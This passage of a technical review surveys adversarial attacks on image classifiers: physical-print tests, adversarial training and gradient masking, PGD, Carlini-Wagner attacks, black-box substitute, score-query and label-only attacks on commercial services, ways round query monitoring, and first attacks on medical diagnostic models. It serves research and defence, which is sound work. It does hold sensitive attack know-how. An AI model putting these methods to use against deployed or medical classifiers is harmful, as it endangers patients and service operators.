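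| Attack | Adversarial file | Photo of the adversarial print | Photo of the clean print |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Iterated FGSM | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Iterated, towards the least likely category | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

Printing did not weaken FGSM, but it removed most of the effect of the attack that was strongest digitally. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterated attacks rely on subtler patterns, which a printer and camera easily destroy. Changes in brightness and contrast had little effect on the perturbations, whereas blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of the iterated ones. The effect of an attack also depended on the perturbation budget. At ε = 2, accuracy on photographs of printed FGSM images was 54.5%, not far below the 65.7% for clean prints.

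An attacker can lower accuracy further by choosing which images to use. When Kurakin and colleagues kept only images that the network misclassified with at least 80% confidence after the digital FGSM attack, accuracy on the photographs fell to 5.1% at ε = 16.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with a newer phone and got a different result. Printing destroyed the perturbations from ordinary FGSM and from a many-step attack, but attacks that accounted for printing when computing the perturbation often reduced accuracy to zero. Whether an ordinary perturbation survives probably depends on the equipment, and an attacker who can test his own printer and camera can find out beforehand.

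### Adversarial training on ImageNet

MNIST is a small problem, and it was unclear whether adversarial training would work on a large one. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio trained Inception v3 on ImageNet using 50 machines. They made half of the images in each batch adversarial by taking a single step towards the least likely category. They drew a new ε for each image, because networks trained with a fixed ε resisted only perturbations of that size.

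Adversarial training worked very well against one-step attacks. At ε = 8 (on a 0 to 255 scale), it raised accuracy on attacked images from 27.2% to 74.5%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 78.4% to 77.6%. But the adversarially trained network classified only 3.0% of images correctly under the iterated attack towards the least likely category, compared with 1.8% for an ordinary network. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterated examples, but saw no benefit and suspected that they needed a much larger network.

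Kurakin and colleagues found that a network trained and tested on ordinary FGSM examples classified 88.7% of the adversarial images correctly at ε = 8, but only 76.6% of the clean ones. An attack shouldn't make images easier to recognise, and they called the effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, and its single step changes the image so regularly that the network can learn to infer the label from the change. The effect disappeared when they used an attack that did not depend on the true label, so they advised against testing defences with FGSM.

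*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) questions this explanation, because its experiments showed label leaking even when the attack didn't use the true labels. It attributes the effect to one-step training in general. After such training, the gradients at the clean and adversarial images can point in slightly opposite directions, so a step meant to raise the loss may lower it.

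### Gradient masking

Kurakin and colleagues still had some hope for their network, even though iterated attacks beat it. Those attacks need the network's weights, and the examples they produce transferred poorly between networks. At ε = 16, 56% of the FGSM examples that fooled one copy of Inception v3 also fooled a second copy, compared with only 13% of those from the iterated attack towards the least likely category. An attacker without the weights would therefore have to rely on one-step attacks, which the network seemed to resist.

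Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that this was wrong. Goodfellow was again a co-author. They pointed out that one-step adversarial training can achieve a low loss in two ways. The network can become robust, so that no permitted perturbation raises the loss much. Or it can change its loss surface so that FGSM stops finding the perturbations that do:

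loss at the FGSM example ≪ maximum loss within the budget

Training rewards both outcomes equally because it measures only the left-hand side. The second outcome is gradient masking, in which a defence hides useful gradients but does not remove the adversarial examples. For example, the loss surface may have a small bump at the clean image. The slope of the bump has little to do with the direction in which the loss rises further away, so a step based on that slope goes in the wrong direction.

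To test for this, Tramèr and colleagues added a random step before the gradient step. The attack uses half of its budget to change every pixel at random, which moves the image off the bump, and the other half to run an ordinary one-step attack from there. If the gradients at the clean image were sound, the random step should waste half the budget. The table shows the error rates on ImageNet at ε = 16/256.

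| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

The random step more than doubled the error of the adversarially trained network. Replacing the first of two gradient steps with a random one even made the attack stronger, so the gradient at the clean image was worse for the attack than a random direction. The gradient pointed the wrong way, even though it was larger on average than in the ordinary network (0.17 compared with 0.10).

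Examples transferred from other networks also got around the problem, because those networks' gradients were intact. The best transfer attack caused an error rate of 40.8%, compared with 26.6% for the one-step attack that used the network's own weights. The same anomaly appeared in the 2014 MNIST figures, but it was much smaller there.

Tramèr and colleagues' remedy was ensemble adversarial training, in which each batch contains examples made against either the network in training or one of several finished networks whose weights stay fixed. The network in training can't weaken the attacks made against the fixed networks by distorting its own gradients. With the larger Inception ResNet v2, the error under the worst transfer attack fell from 34.5% with ordinary adversarial training to 27.0%, while the error on unaltered images rose from 19.8% to 20.2%.

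This protects only against attackers who don't have the weights. The networks did about as badly as before against the attack with a random first step. Tramèr and colleagues' network still came first of 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition on defences, with 95.3% accuracy averaged over the submitted attacks. The eventual winner had the same average but got only 11.8% right under some attacks. The entry with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, made random changes to the images before passing them to Tramèr and colleagues' network. Average accuracy is of little use to a defender, because an attacker will use whichever attack works best.

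### Projected gradient descent and the min-max problem

The other way to prevent gradient masking is to train on an attack that the network can't evade so easily. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began by stating what adversarial training should achieve:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

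The attacker solves the maximum inside the brackets by finding the worst perturbation for each image, and the defender solves the minimum outside by finding weights for which even that perturbation does little harm. If the result is close to zero, no attack within the budget can succeed, including attacks nobody has invented yet. FGSM training uses a single step to solve the inner problem, and the solution is often poor.

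Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD) instead. It is iterated FGSM with a random start:

1. Change every pixel by a random amount between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Bring any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value back to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2 a set number of times.

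Suppose a pixel has the value 120, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. If the random start puts the pixel at 125 and the gradient points toward a brighter value, the pixel moves to 127 and then to 129, which step 4 reduces to 128. If changes elsewhere in the image have reversed the gradient for this pixel, the next update lowers it to 126. FGSM would have changed the pixel only once, to 128 or 112.

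A stronger attack could still exist, since the loss has many separate peaks within the budget and each run of PGD climbs only one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs reached many different peaks, all of nearly the same height. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, and that a network trained to resist PGD would resist all such attacks. The evidence is experimental and can't exclude a high, narrow peak that PGD keeps missing.

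The network is then trained on the PGD examples as if they were ordinary images. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a correct direction for reducing the worst-case loss. The theorem requires a smooth loss and the exact worst perturbation. Neither condition holds here, but in practice the adversarial loss fell steadily.

On MNIST, with ε = 0.3 on a 0 to 1 scale, the trained network classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack, which took the worst result from 20 runs of 100 steps. MNIST is an unusually easy case. Its pixels are almost all black or white, so rounding each to the nearer value undoes most changes smaller than 0.5. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding gives similar robustness without adversarial training.

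CIFAR-10, the small colour photographs, has no such shortcut. With ε = 8 (0 to 255 scale) and seven PGD steps in training, the results were:

| Test | Accuracy of the adversarially trained network |
|---|---|
| Clean images | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The same architecture with ordinary training classified 95.2% of clean images correctly, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about eight percentage points and left more than half of the images vulnerable. Mądry and colleagues called this "still far from satisfactory". On MNIST, the protection also ended abruptly when the attacker used larger perturbations than those allowed in training.

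The size of the network mattered. A small network that could learn to classify clean images well gave the same answer for every image when trained against PGD. Mądry and colleagues explained that a robust network needs a more complicated boundary because it has to keep a whole box of possible images around each training image on the correct side. This may help explain why Kurakin and colleagues gained nothing from training on iterated attacks on ImageNet, which is much harder.

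PGD training also takes far more computation than ordinary training. Each attack step needs its own run of backpropagation, so seven steps plus the weight update take about eight times as much. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) describes the first use of the method on ImageNet, with 53 workers computing in parallel. PGD training still became the standard form of adversarial training, and researchers later applied it to medical models.

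### Defensive distillation and the Carlini-Wagner attack

Many researchers looked for a defence that needed less computation. Defensive distillation, which seemed very successful, trains two networks with the same architecture. The first learns from the usual labels, but its scores are divided by a constant T before they are converted to probabilities, which makes the probabilities less extreme. The second learns to reproduce those probabilities instead of the labels. Researchers hoped these softer targets would prevent overfitting and remove the network's blind spots.

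In the original tests, distillation reduced the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that distillation also worked against FGSM. In the same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, showed that the attacks were failing only because distillation makes the network's final scores very large, which breaks the computation of the gradient.

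For example, in a network with a single sigmoid output, the gradient for each pixel contains the factor p − y, where p is the predicted probability and y is the true answer. For a sick patient (y = 1), a score of 5 gives p = 0.993 and a factor of −0.007, which is small but usable. A score of 20 gives p = 0.999999998, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to exactly 1. The factor is then 0, which makes every entry of the gradient 0. The attack has no direction to follow, although an adversarial example may be very close by.

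Carlini and Wagner modified a standard attack by scaling the distilled network's scores back down and making two other small changes. The modified attack made the network give the wrong answer they had chosen for 96.4% of MNIST digits, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The distilled network was no more resistant than an unprotected one.

Carlini and Wagner (2016) followed this with a stronger set of attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returning to the 2013 idea of searching for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer. They compared different functions to replace the loss in that search, and found that the choice could greatly affect the attack's success. They built three versions, one minimising the number of changed pixels, one the 2-norm and one the maximum norm. All three succeeded on every image they tried, with or without distillation,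 and made smaller changes than earlier attacks. In an extreme case, they fooled Inception v3 by changing only the last bit of each pixel value, a difference of one grey level.

Carlini and Wagner also broke distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They made adversarial examples that an unprotected network misclassified with high confidence, and these transferred to the distilled network. They proposed this as a test that every new defence should pass. It is a good test for gradient masking, because a defence that only damages its own gradients can't stop examples made on another network.

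### Nine defences in 2018

By 2018, researchers routinely tested new defences against iterated attacks, and many reported success. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined all nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, that were claimed to withstand white-box attacks but had no mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on gradient masking. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, under the conditions set in the original papers.

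The three causes they found each needed a different remedy.

**Missing or wrong gradients.** Some defences process the image with an operation that has no useful gradient, such as JPEG compression. Athalye and colleagues ran the image through the real defence to get the network's answer, but computed the gradient as if the operation were a similar, smooth one. Because compression hardly changes an image, they could ignore it when computing the gradient. Each gradient is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps.

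**Random gradients.** Other defences change the image or the network randomly at each use, so a gradient computed for one random choice is a poor guide to the next. Attackers can get around this by averaging the gradient over many random choices. One defence resized the image by a random amount and padded its edges. The paper proposing it described an attack on so many possible combinations as computationally impossible, but averaging reduced the network's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

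**Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when a defence processes an image repeatedly. The defence then acts like an extremely deep network, in which gradients shrink to nothing or grow out of control. Athalye and colleagues avoided the long computation by searching only among images that the defence leaves unchanged, or by using the smooth substitute described above. Defense-GAN, the one defence they defeated only partially, belongs to this group.

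Goodfellow and his colleagues had designed one of the defeated defences, thermometer encoding, to break the linearity that he blamed for adversarial examples. The encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, like the mercury in a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel then either does nothing or flips a whole digit. Because the encoding has no slope, the team designed a special attack for it, trained the network on that attack and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

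Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding's steps with a ramp when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%. PGD training without the encoding did better, at 47%. The original paper had contained a clue, since examples transferred from another network had reduced accuracy to 67%, while the supposedly stronger white-box attack had reduced it only to 80%.

The table compares some of the claims with the results of the new attacks. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.031 on a 0 to 1 scale, about eight grey levels out of 255, except for the image transformations, where the limit was on the 2-norm of the change.

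| Defence | Images | Accuracy claimed | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations such as compression | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves images towards more probable ones | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
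| PGD training | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 47% |

The two defences that held up, PGD training and the cascade method from the paper on label leaking, were both forms of adversarial training. The claimed accuracy of the cascade method was only 16%, at half the perturbation budget.

### Adaptive attacks

Athalye and colleagues listed signs that a defence is masking its gradients:

- a one-step attack does better than an iterated one
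- a black-box attack does better than a white-box one
- an attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images
- random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none
- a much larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

All of these should be impossible if the white-box attack is working properly. The third is the easiest to check, since an attacker with no limit can replace the image entirely. But a defence can show none of these signs and still fail, so Athalye and colleagues also said that anyone proposing a defence must test it with an adaptive attack. This attack is designed after the defence is complete, by someone who knows how the defence works and tries to exploit that knowledge. If the defence changes afterwards, the attack must change too. They compared this final attack to the test set in ordinary machine learning, which gives a reliable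 result only if the design is already finished.

The rule is demanding because an attacker needs to find only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does. A failed attack is weak evidence that a defence works, especially when its designers ran the attack themselves and had little reason to make it succeed. Keeping the defence secret is not a good alternative. Athalye and colleagues thought a convincing test should at least let the attacker know the architecture and the training method and query the model.

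Combining defences hasn't helped much. According to *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* (2021), Tramèr and others showed in 2020 that an attacker can defeat a complicated defence by targeting its main component, and that ensembles of defences do no better than their best member.

### Robust accuracy since 2018

RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, tests its entries with the same program, AutoAttack, to make results comparable. AutoAttack runs several white-box and black-box attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if the model withstands all of them. For CIFAR-10, the usual limit on perturbations is 8/255 in the maximum norm, the same limit Mądry and colleagues used.

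*Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, reproduces a version of the ranking with entries up to 2024. The top model, published in 2023, had 93.27% clean accuracy and 71.07% robust accuracy. The best 2024 entry had 69.71% robust accuracy. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, which lists results from RobustBench, still ranks the 2023 model first, but it tracks only three models, so a better one from 2025 or 2026 could easily be missing.

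Robust accuracy has risen by about 25 percentage points since Mądry and colleagues' 45.8%, and the real gain is slightly larger because AutoAttack is a harder test than 20 steps of PGD. The loss of clean accuracy has also shrunk. The 2023 model is only about two points below the ordinary network that Mądry and colleagues used for comparison in 2017, although a modern network without adversarial training would do better than that older network. Robustness now takes a great deal of computation. The 2023 model uses a very large network and trained on an additional 50 million synthetic images, a thousand times as many as in CIFAR-10's own training set.

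Even so, the best model in that ranking misclassifies more than a quarter of tiny pictures in ten everyday categories under a perturbation of eight grey levels. The true failure rate may be higher, because AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks that isn't tailored to any particular defence. RobustBench therefore also invites adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack's checks suggest that it has overestimated a model's accuracy, and records the lowest accuracy found for each model.

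## Attacks without access to the model, 2016 to 2018

A company that runs a diagnostic model on its own server can keep the weights private. Attackers can't compute the model's gradients without the weights, so this once looked like good protection. Researchers already knew that adversarial examples transfer between networks, but to exploit that, an attacker had to train another network, which seemed to require a large collection of labelled images.

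In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Goodfellow, Jha and colleagues (2016) described an attack that doesn't require access to the target model's internals. The attacker sends images to the target, sees only the label it gives each one, and uses those labels to build a training set for a substitute model.

### Training a substitute

The method has five steps:

1. Collect a few images of the right kind and choose an architecture that suits the task.
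2. Send the images to the target and record its labels.
3. Train the substitute model on those labels.
4. Make a new image from each image in the set, add the new ones to the set and go back to step 2.
5. After several rounds, compute adversarial examples against the substitute and send them to the target.

In step 4, the attacker wants new images whose labels will teach the substitute the most. From an image x that the target has labelled l, he makes

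x + λ sign(∇ₓF_l(x))

where F_l is the substitute's output for the label l. With λ = 0.1 on a 0 to 1 scale, every pixel moves by a tenth of the range in the direction to which that output is most sensitive. The target's label for the new image then helps to locate its decision boundary, the border between one answer and another. Papernot and colleagues also tried choosing new images with random noise, but the substitutes failed to learn from them.

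For a realistic test, the researchers uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits from MNIST to MetaMind, an online service that trained a network automatically, hid its architecture and returned only labels. The network classified 94.97% of digits correctly. The researchers trained one substitute starting from 150 MNIST test digits and another starting from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad. The training set doubled in each of six rounds, so the 100 drawn digits became 6,400 images, and the 150 MNIST digits would have become 9,600. The substitutes reached only 81.2% and 67.0% accuracy, respectively. But MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of the FGSM examples made with the first and 78.72% of those made with the second, at ε = 0.3 on a 0 to 1 scale.

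They repeated the attack on digit classifiers they had trained through services from Amazon and Google. The table shows the share of adversarial examples that each target misclassified, again at ε = 0.3. The substitute was either a neural network or a logistic regression, a linear classifier.

| Queries to train the substitute | Amazon, neural substitute | Amazon, linear substitute | Google, neural substitute | Google, linear substitute |
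|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The refinements periodically reversed the direction of the step and, in later rounds, extended only a random selection of the images. They cut the number of queries by more than two thirds with little loss in the attack's effectiveness.

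The experiment does not establish that the commercial services were as vulnerable as these figures suggest. The researchers supplied the training data themselves, and the task was MNIST, where digits remain readable after a change of 0.3 per pixel. Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was itself a logistic regression. The researchers also trained a target network on their own machine to classify colour pictures of 43 kinds of traffic sign, and its error rate was between 64% and 69% at the same ε.

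The attacker doesn't need to guess the target's architecture exactly. In a test on digits at ε = 0.4, adversarial examples made with a substitute of the same architecture fooled the target 76% of the time. The rate was 61% to 66% for other substitutes with convolutional layers and 43% to 54% for those without. Papernot and colleagues describe the effect of architecture as limited, which seems fair if the attacker picks the right general type.

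A substitute also gets around gradient masking, as other transfer attacks do. Papernot and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples with ε = 0.15 and attacked it with ε = 0.3. FGSM with the network's own gradients caused an error rate of 10%, while examples from a substitute caused 39%. When they raised the training ε to 0.3, the error rate on the substitute's examples fell to 1.3%.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

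If the target returns probabilities, the attacker can do without a substitute. He raises one pixel value slightly, lowers it slightly, and compares the two results. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, estimated each entry of the gradient in this way:

gᵢ ≈ [f(x + h eᵢ) − f(x − h eᵢ)] / 2h

Here f is a loss computed from the returned probabilities, eᵢ selects the i-th pixel value, and h is a small step. The estimates were then used in the Carlini-Wagner attack.

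Chen and colleagues attacked Inception v3, which takes 268,203 values per image, so estimating a single full gradient would have taken 536,406 queries, two per value. To reduce the number of queries, they estimated and updated only 128 values at a time. They also searched for a coarse 32 by 32 pixel perturbation and enlarged it to fit the image, which left far fewer values to optimise.

With these savings, the attack fooled Inception v3 on 88.9% of 150 photographs, compared with 100% for the white-box version. It used up to 384,000 queries per image to estimate 192,000 gradient entries. The perturbations were about three times as large as the white-box ones, though still hard to see. The step size h was 0.0001 on a 0 to 1 scale, far less than one grey level. Saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would round this step away, so the attacker needs either a model that accepts finer values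 or a larger step.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, needed far fewer queries because they changed all the pixels at once. They made two copies of the image, added a random pattern to one and subtracted it from the other, and compared the probabilities the target model gave to the answer they wanted. If the probability was higher with the pattern added, the pattern pointed roughly along the gradient. For each gradient estimate, they used 50 of these noisy images, averaged the patterns weighted by their effect on the probability, and took a PGD step along the result. The estimate is crude, but PGD uses only the signs of the gradient and can correct errors at the next step.

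They tested the attack on Inception v3 with ε = 0.05, or about 13 grey levels if pixel values ran from 0 to 1. For each image, they chose a wrong answer at random and counted the attack as a success only if the model gave that answer.

| What the target returns | Success rate | Median queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
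| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

When the attackers had no probabilities, they made 50 slightly noisy copies of the image and used the number that received the target label as a score instead. This multiplies the number of queries by 50, which accounts for most of the increase in the last row.

Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition, charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries for one of its services at the time. At that price, an attack would cost about $28 per image using all the probabilities and about $6,500 using only the labels. Ilyas and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, which Google had trained on its own data and which returned scores for only some of its labels. With ε = 0.1, they made it label a photograph of skiers as a dog. They report this result for only one image and don't say how many queries it took.

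### Searching the boundary from labels alone

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, designed an attack for targets that return only a label. Most attacks start from the clean image and move away until the answer changes. Their Boundary Attack starts from an image that already gets the wrong answer, such as random noise, and moves towards the clean image. At each step it

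- moves a little in a random direction, keeping its distance from the clean image
- moves slightly closer to the clean image
- keeps the new image only if the target still gives the wrong answer.

The attack moves the image along the decision boundary towards the closest point to the original image that it can find. It adjusts the length of its sideways moves so that about half of them leave the model's answer wrong. If far fewer do, the moves are too long for the local shape of the boundary.

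The Boundary Attack needed an average of 1.2 million queries per image against ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier. The Carlini-Wagner attack used about 16,000 gradient computations on the same network. The Boundary Attack's final perturbations were about as small as those from gradient attacks. An attacker who only wants the change to be hard to see can stop much earlier. In one targeted example, the image clearly looked like a cat after about 10,000 queries, while the network still classified it as a Dalmatian.

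The attack never uses a gradient, so gradient masking doesn't stop it. It still found small perturbations that fooled networks trained with defensive distillation. Brendel and colleagues also tried it on two commercial Clarifai models that recognise brands and celebrities. These models were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks, and some of the altered pictures had slightly noticeable noise.

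Later attacks of this kind need fewer queries. *ADBA* (2024) reports high success rates with few queries on six ImageNet networks, and better results than four earlier label-only attacks.

### Why adversarial examples transfer

The query attacks work on the target directly, whereas a substitute is useful only if its adversarial examples transfer to the target. Papernot and colleagues suspected that the gradients of the substitute and target have similar signs, which would make the two models' FGSM perturbations similar. On MNIST, the signs agreed more often than expected by chance, mainly for pixels in the middle of the image, where the digit is.

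Goodfellow's idea that different networks all come to resemble the same linear classifier fits networks trained on large photographs less well. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found that the gradients of different ImageNet networks are almost perpendicular to each other. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) describes work that found the networks' weights differ too.

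But a perturbation can still transfer between models whose gradients are almost perpendicular. Suppose that two linear classifiers each have 268,203 weights of equal size, and that the signs agree for 52% of them. The angle between their gradients, which are simply the weights, is then about 88 degrees. An FGSM perturbation made for one classifier pushes the other's score in the intended direction at 52% of the inputs and in the opposite direction at 48%, a surplus of about 10,700 inputs. Random noise typically gives a surplus of about 520 in one direction or the other, so the transferred perturbation is about 20 times as effective.

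Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how far apart the decision boundaries of different networks are. Moving from an image of a digit in an adversarial direction, they reached one network's boundary at an average distance of 1.64 in the 2-norm. A second network's boundary was on average only 0.32 from the first. A perturbation slightly larger than needed to fool one network will therefore usually fool the other. Adversarial training increased the gap to 0.63, which is still far too small to stop perturbations of length 5.

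They also counted how many mutually perpendicular perturbations of a digit would fool a network. For fully connected networks, the average was about 44, of which 25 also fooled a second network. For convolutional networks, it was 15, of which 2 also fooled a second network. Two networks are more likely to share vulnerabilities when each is vulnerable in many directions.

These measurements show how similar the boundaries are, but not why. The fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 would explain the similarity.

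Adversarial examples do not always transfer between models. Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of MNIST on which they did not transfer between linear and quadratic models, although both kinds were vulnerable to direct attack. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that transfer rates in practice range from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models, the data and other factors. Adversarial training can also block transfer when it is strong enough. *RobustBlack* (2024) reports that examples made on undefended networks do not transfer to adversarially trained ones, and that examples made on a robust substitute are less effective against an undefended target. An attacker therefore benefits from knowing whether the target was adversarially trained.

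### Targeted errors and ensembles

Liu and colleagues tested transfer between five ImageNet networks, using 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. Untargeted examples made for one network reduced the accuracy of the others to between 5% and 39%. Targeted examples also caused errors in the other networks, but almost never produced the answer the attacker had chosen.

A likely reason is that an untargeted perturbation only has to leave the region of the correct answer, and the boundary of that region is roughly the same across networks. A targeted one has to enter the region of one particular wrong answer out of 999, and the arrangement of those regions may differ much more between networks. A model with only two possible answers lacks this protection, as *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) points out about security software.

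Transfer also depends on the size of the change. The untargeted examples in these tests changed pixel values by about 23 grey levels out of 255 (root mean square). Examples with changes below 2 grey levels fooled the network they were made for but transferred poorly. An attacker who relies on transfer may therefore have to make a more visible change.

Liu and colleagues' solution was to attack several substitutes at once. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, writes the method as

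minimise −log(Σᵢ αᵢ Jᵢ(x′, l′)) + λ‖x′ − x‖

where Jᵢ is the probability that substitute i gives to the wrong answer l′, the weights αᵢ add up to 1, and λ sets the penalty on the size of the change. A perturbation that works on one network may depend on a quirk of that network. One that works on several is more likely to exploit something they have in common, which the target may share as well.

With this method, a large share of targeted examples transferred between the ImageNet networks. Liu and colleagues also used it to attack Clarifai's service without knowing its model, training data or full set of labels, and without sending queries to train a substitute. Ilyas and colleagues reported in 2018 that 18% of the targeted examples transferred to Clarifai. That rate is too low to rely on for any one image, but it may be enough for an attacker who has many images and can tolerate failures.

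### Comparing the attacks by access

The figures in the table come from different networks and perturbation sizes, so they show only the general scale of each cost.

| Attack | What the attacker must know | What it costs | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Architecture and weights | Dozens to thousands of gradient computations per image, on the attacker's own machine | Theft of the weights; the attack itself needs no queries |
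| Substitute | The task and some sample images, with labels from the target or another source | 800 to 6,400 queries for digits, paid once for all images; none with ready-made substitutes | A run of odd, synthetic images during training; failed attempts afterwards |
| Score-query | The probabilities the target returns | A median of 11,550 queries (Ilyas and colleagues) or up to 384,000 (Chen and colleagues) for each image | Thousands of nearly identical images |
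| Label-query | The label, and one image that already gets the wrong answer | 1.2 million queries (Brendel and colleagues) or a median of 2.7 million (Ilyas and colleagues) for each image | Very many similar images, most of them close to the decision boundary |

An attacker with many images to alter has good reason to prefer a substitute model, because building one takes the same effort however many images it is used on. Querying the target model's scores is more dependable for producing a particular wrong answer on a single image.

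### Query limits and monitoring

Returning less information is the simplest defence against query attacks. In Ilyas and colleagues' tests, hiding the probabilities raised the median number of queries more than 200-fold. If a service allowed 1,000 queries a day, an attack that could see all the probabilities would take 12 days, and one that could see only the label would take more than seven years. Newer attacks need fewer queries, so the real delay would be shorter. Hiding the probabilities also makes a medical model less useful, because a doctor may want to know whether the predicted risk is 51% or 99%.

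A service can also watch for suspicious queries, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes two ways to do so. One compares each new image with earlier ones and raises an alarm when too many are similar. The other looks for accounts that send many images for which the model's top two probabilities are nearly equal, since an attacker close to success will be sending images near the decision boundary.

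Both approaches have weaknesses. Known label-only attacks get past Blacklight, one of the detectors that check for similar images. Such detectors can also flag harmless series of similar images, such as the security camera stills mentioned in the 2026 paper and, presumably, neighbouring slices of a CT scan. A detector that checks for near-equal probabilities might flag a clinic that sends mostly borderline cases.

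Monitoring for substitute training has similar limits. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) concludes that detectors which analyse query patterns are good at catching large numbers of structured queries but may miss attackers who imitate normal use. Papernot and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that several users could divide the queries among themselves, which would make detection by account much harder. If the attacker makes adversarial examples on ready-made substitutes, as Liu and colleagues did, there is no series of queries to detect before the altered image arrives.

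## The first attacks on medical classifiers, 2018 to 2019

Until 2018, researchers tested attacks on image classifiers mostly with digits, traffic signs and everyday photographs. In April of that year, two groups used medical images instead. One wanted a stricter way to compare models, and the other wanted security researchers to consider medicine as a target.

### Comparing models that look equally good

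A network with millions of weights can partly memorise a small medical dataset, and testing it on images from the same collection may not show how well it handles unusual cases. Because unusual cases are expensive to collect and label, Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018) proposed adversarial examples as a cheaper test in *Generalizability vs. Robustness*.

They trained three networks to sort close-up photographs of skin lesions into ten categories. They used half of a library of 1,300 images for training and the rest for testing. They attacked each network with adversarial examples made on separately trained networks, using the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and two methods that concentrate their changes on the lesion. As a control, they added random noise to images, keeping them as similar to the originals, by a standard measure, as the adversarial examples were. The table shows each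 network's accuracy.

| Network | Clean images | Random noise | Average over all three attacks | FGSM alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 71.0% | 69.3% | 64.1% | 52.1% |
| Inception v4 | 81.0% | 76.1% | 63.3% | 43.0% |
| MobileNet | 80.0% | 64.7% | 56.4% | 27.4% |

On clean images, the accuracies of Inception v4 and MobileNet differ by one percentage point, and a developer might well choose MobileNet because it is much smaller. Under attack, the gap is 16 points for FGSM but averages 7 points because the other two attacks did little damage. MobileNet also lost 15 points to ordinary noise, so a simpler test would also have revealed a difference between the two models.

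The difference was clearer in networks that outline brain structures on MRI scans. Their accuracy is usually measured by the Dice score, the overlap between the network's outline and the true one on a scale from 0 to 1. Of two common designs, U-Net fell from 0.862 on clean scans to 0.453 under attack, and DenseNet fell from 0.861 to 0.667. These figures come from about five test scans, since Paschali and colleagues had only 27 and trained on most of them.

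### Three diagnostic classifiers

Finlayson and colleagues chose three tasks on which networks had reportedly performed about as well as doctors. The first classifier was meant to detect diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina caused by diabetes) serious enough to warrant referral to a specialist. The second was meant to detect pneumothorax on chest X-rays, and the third melanoma on close-ups of moles. All the images came from public collections.

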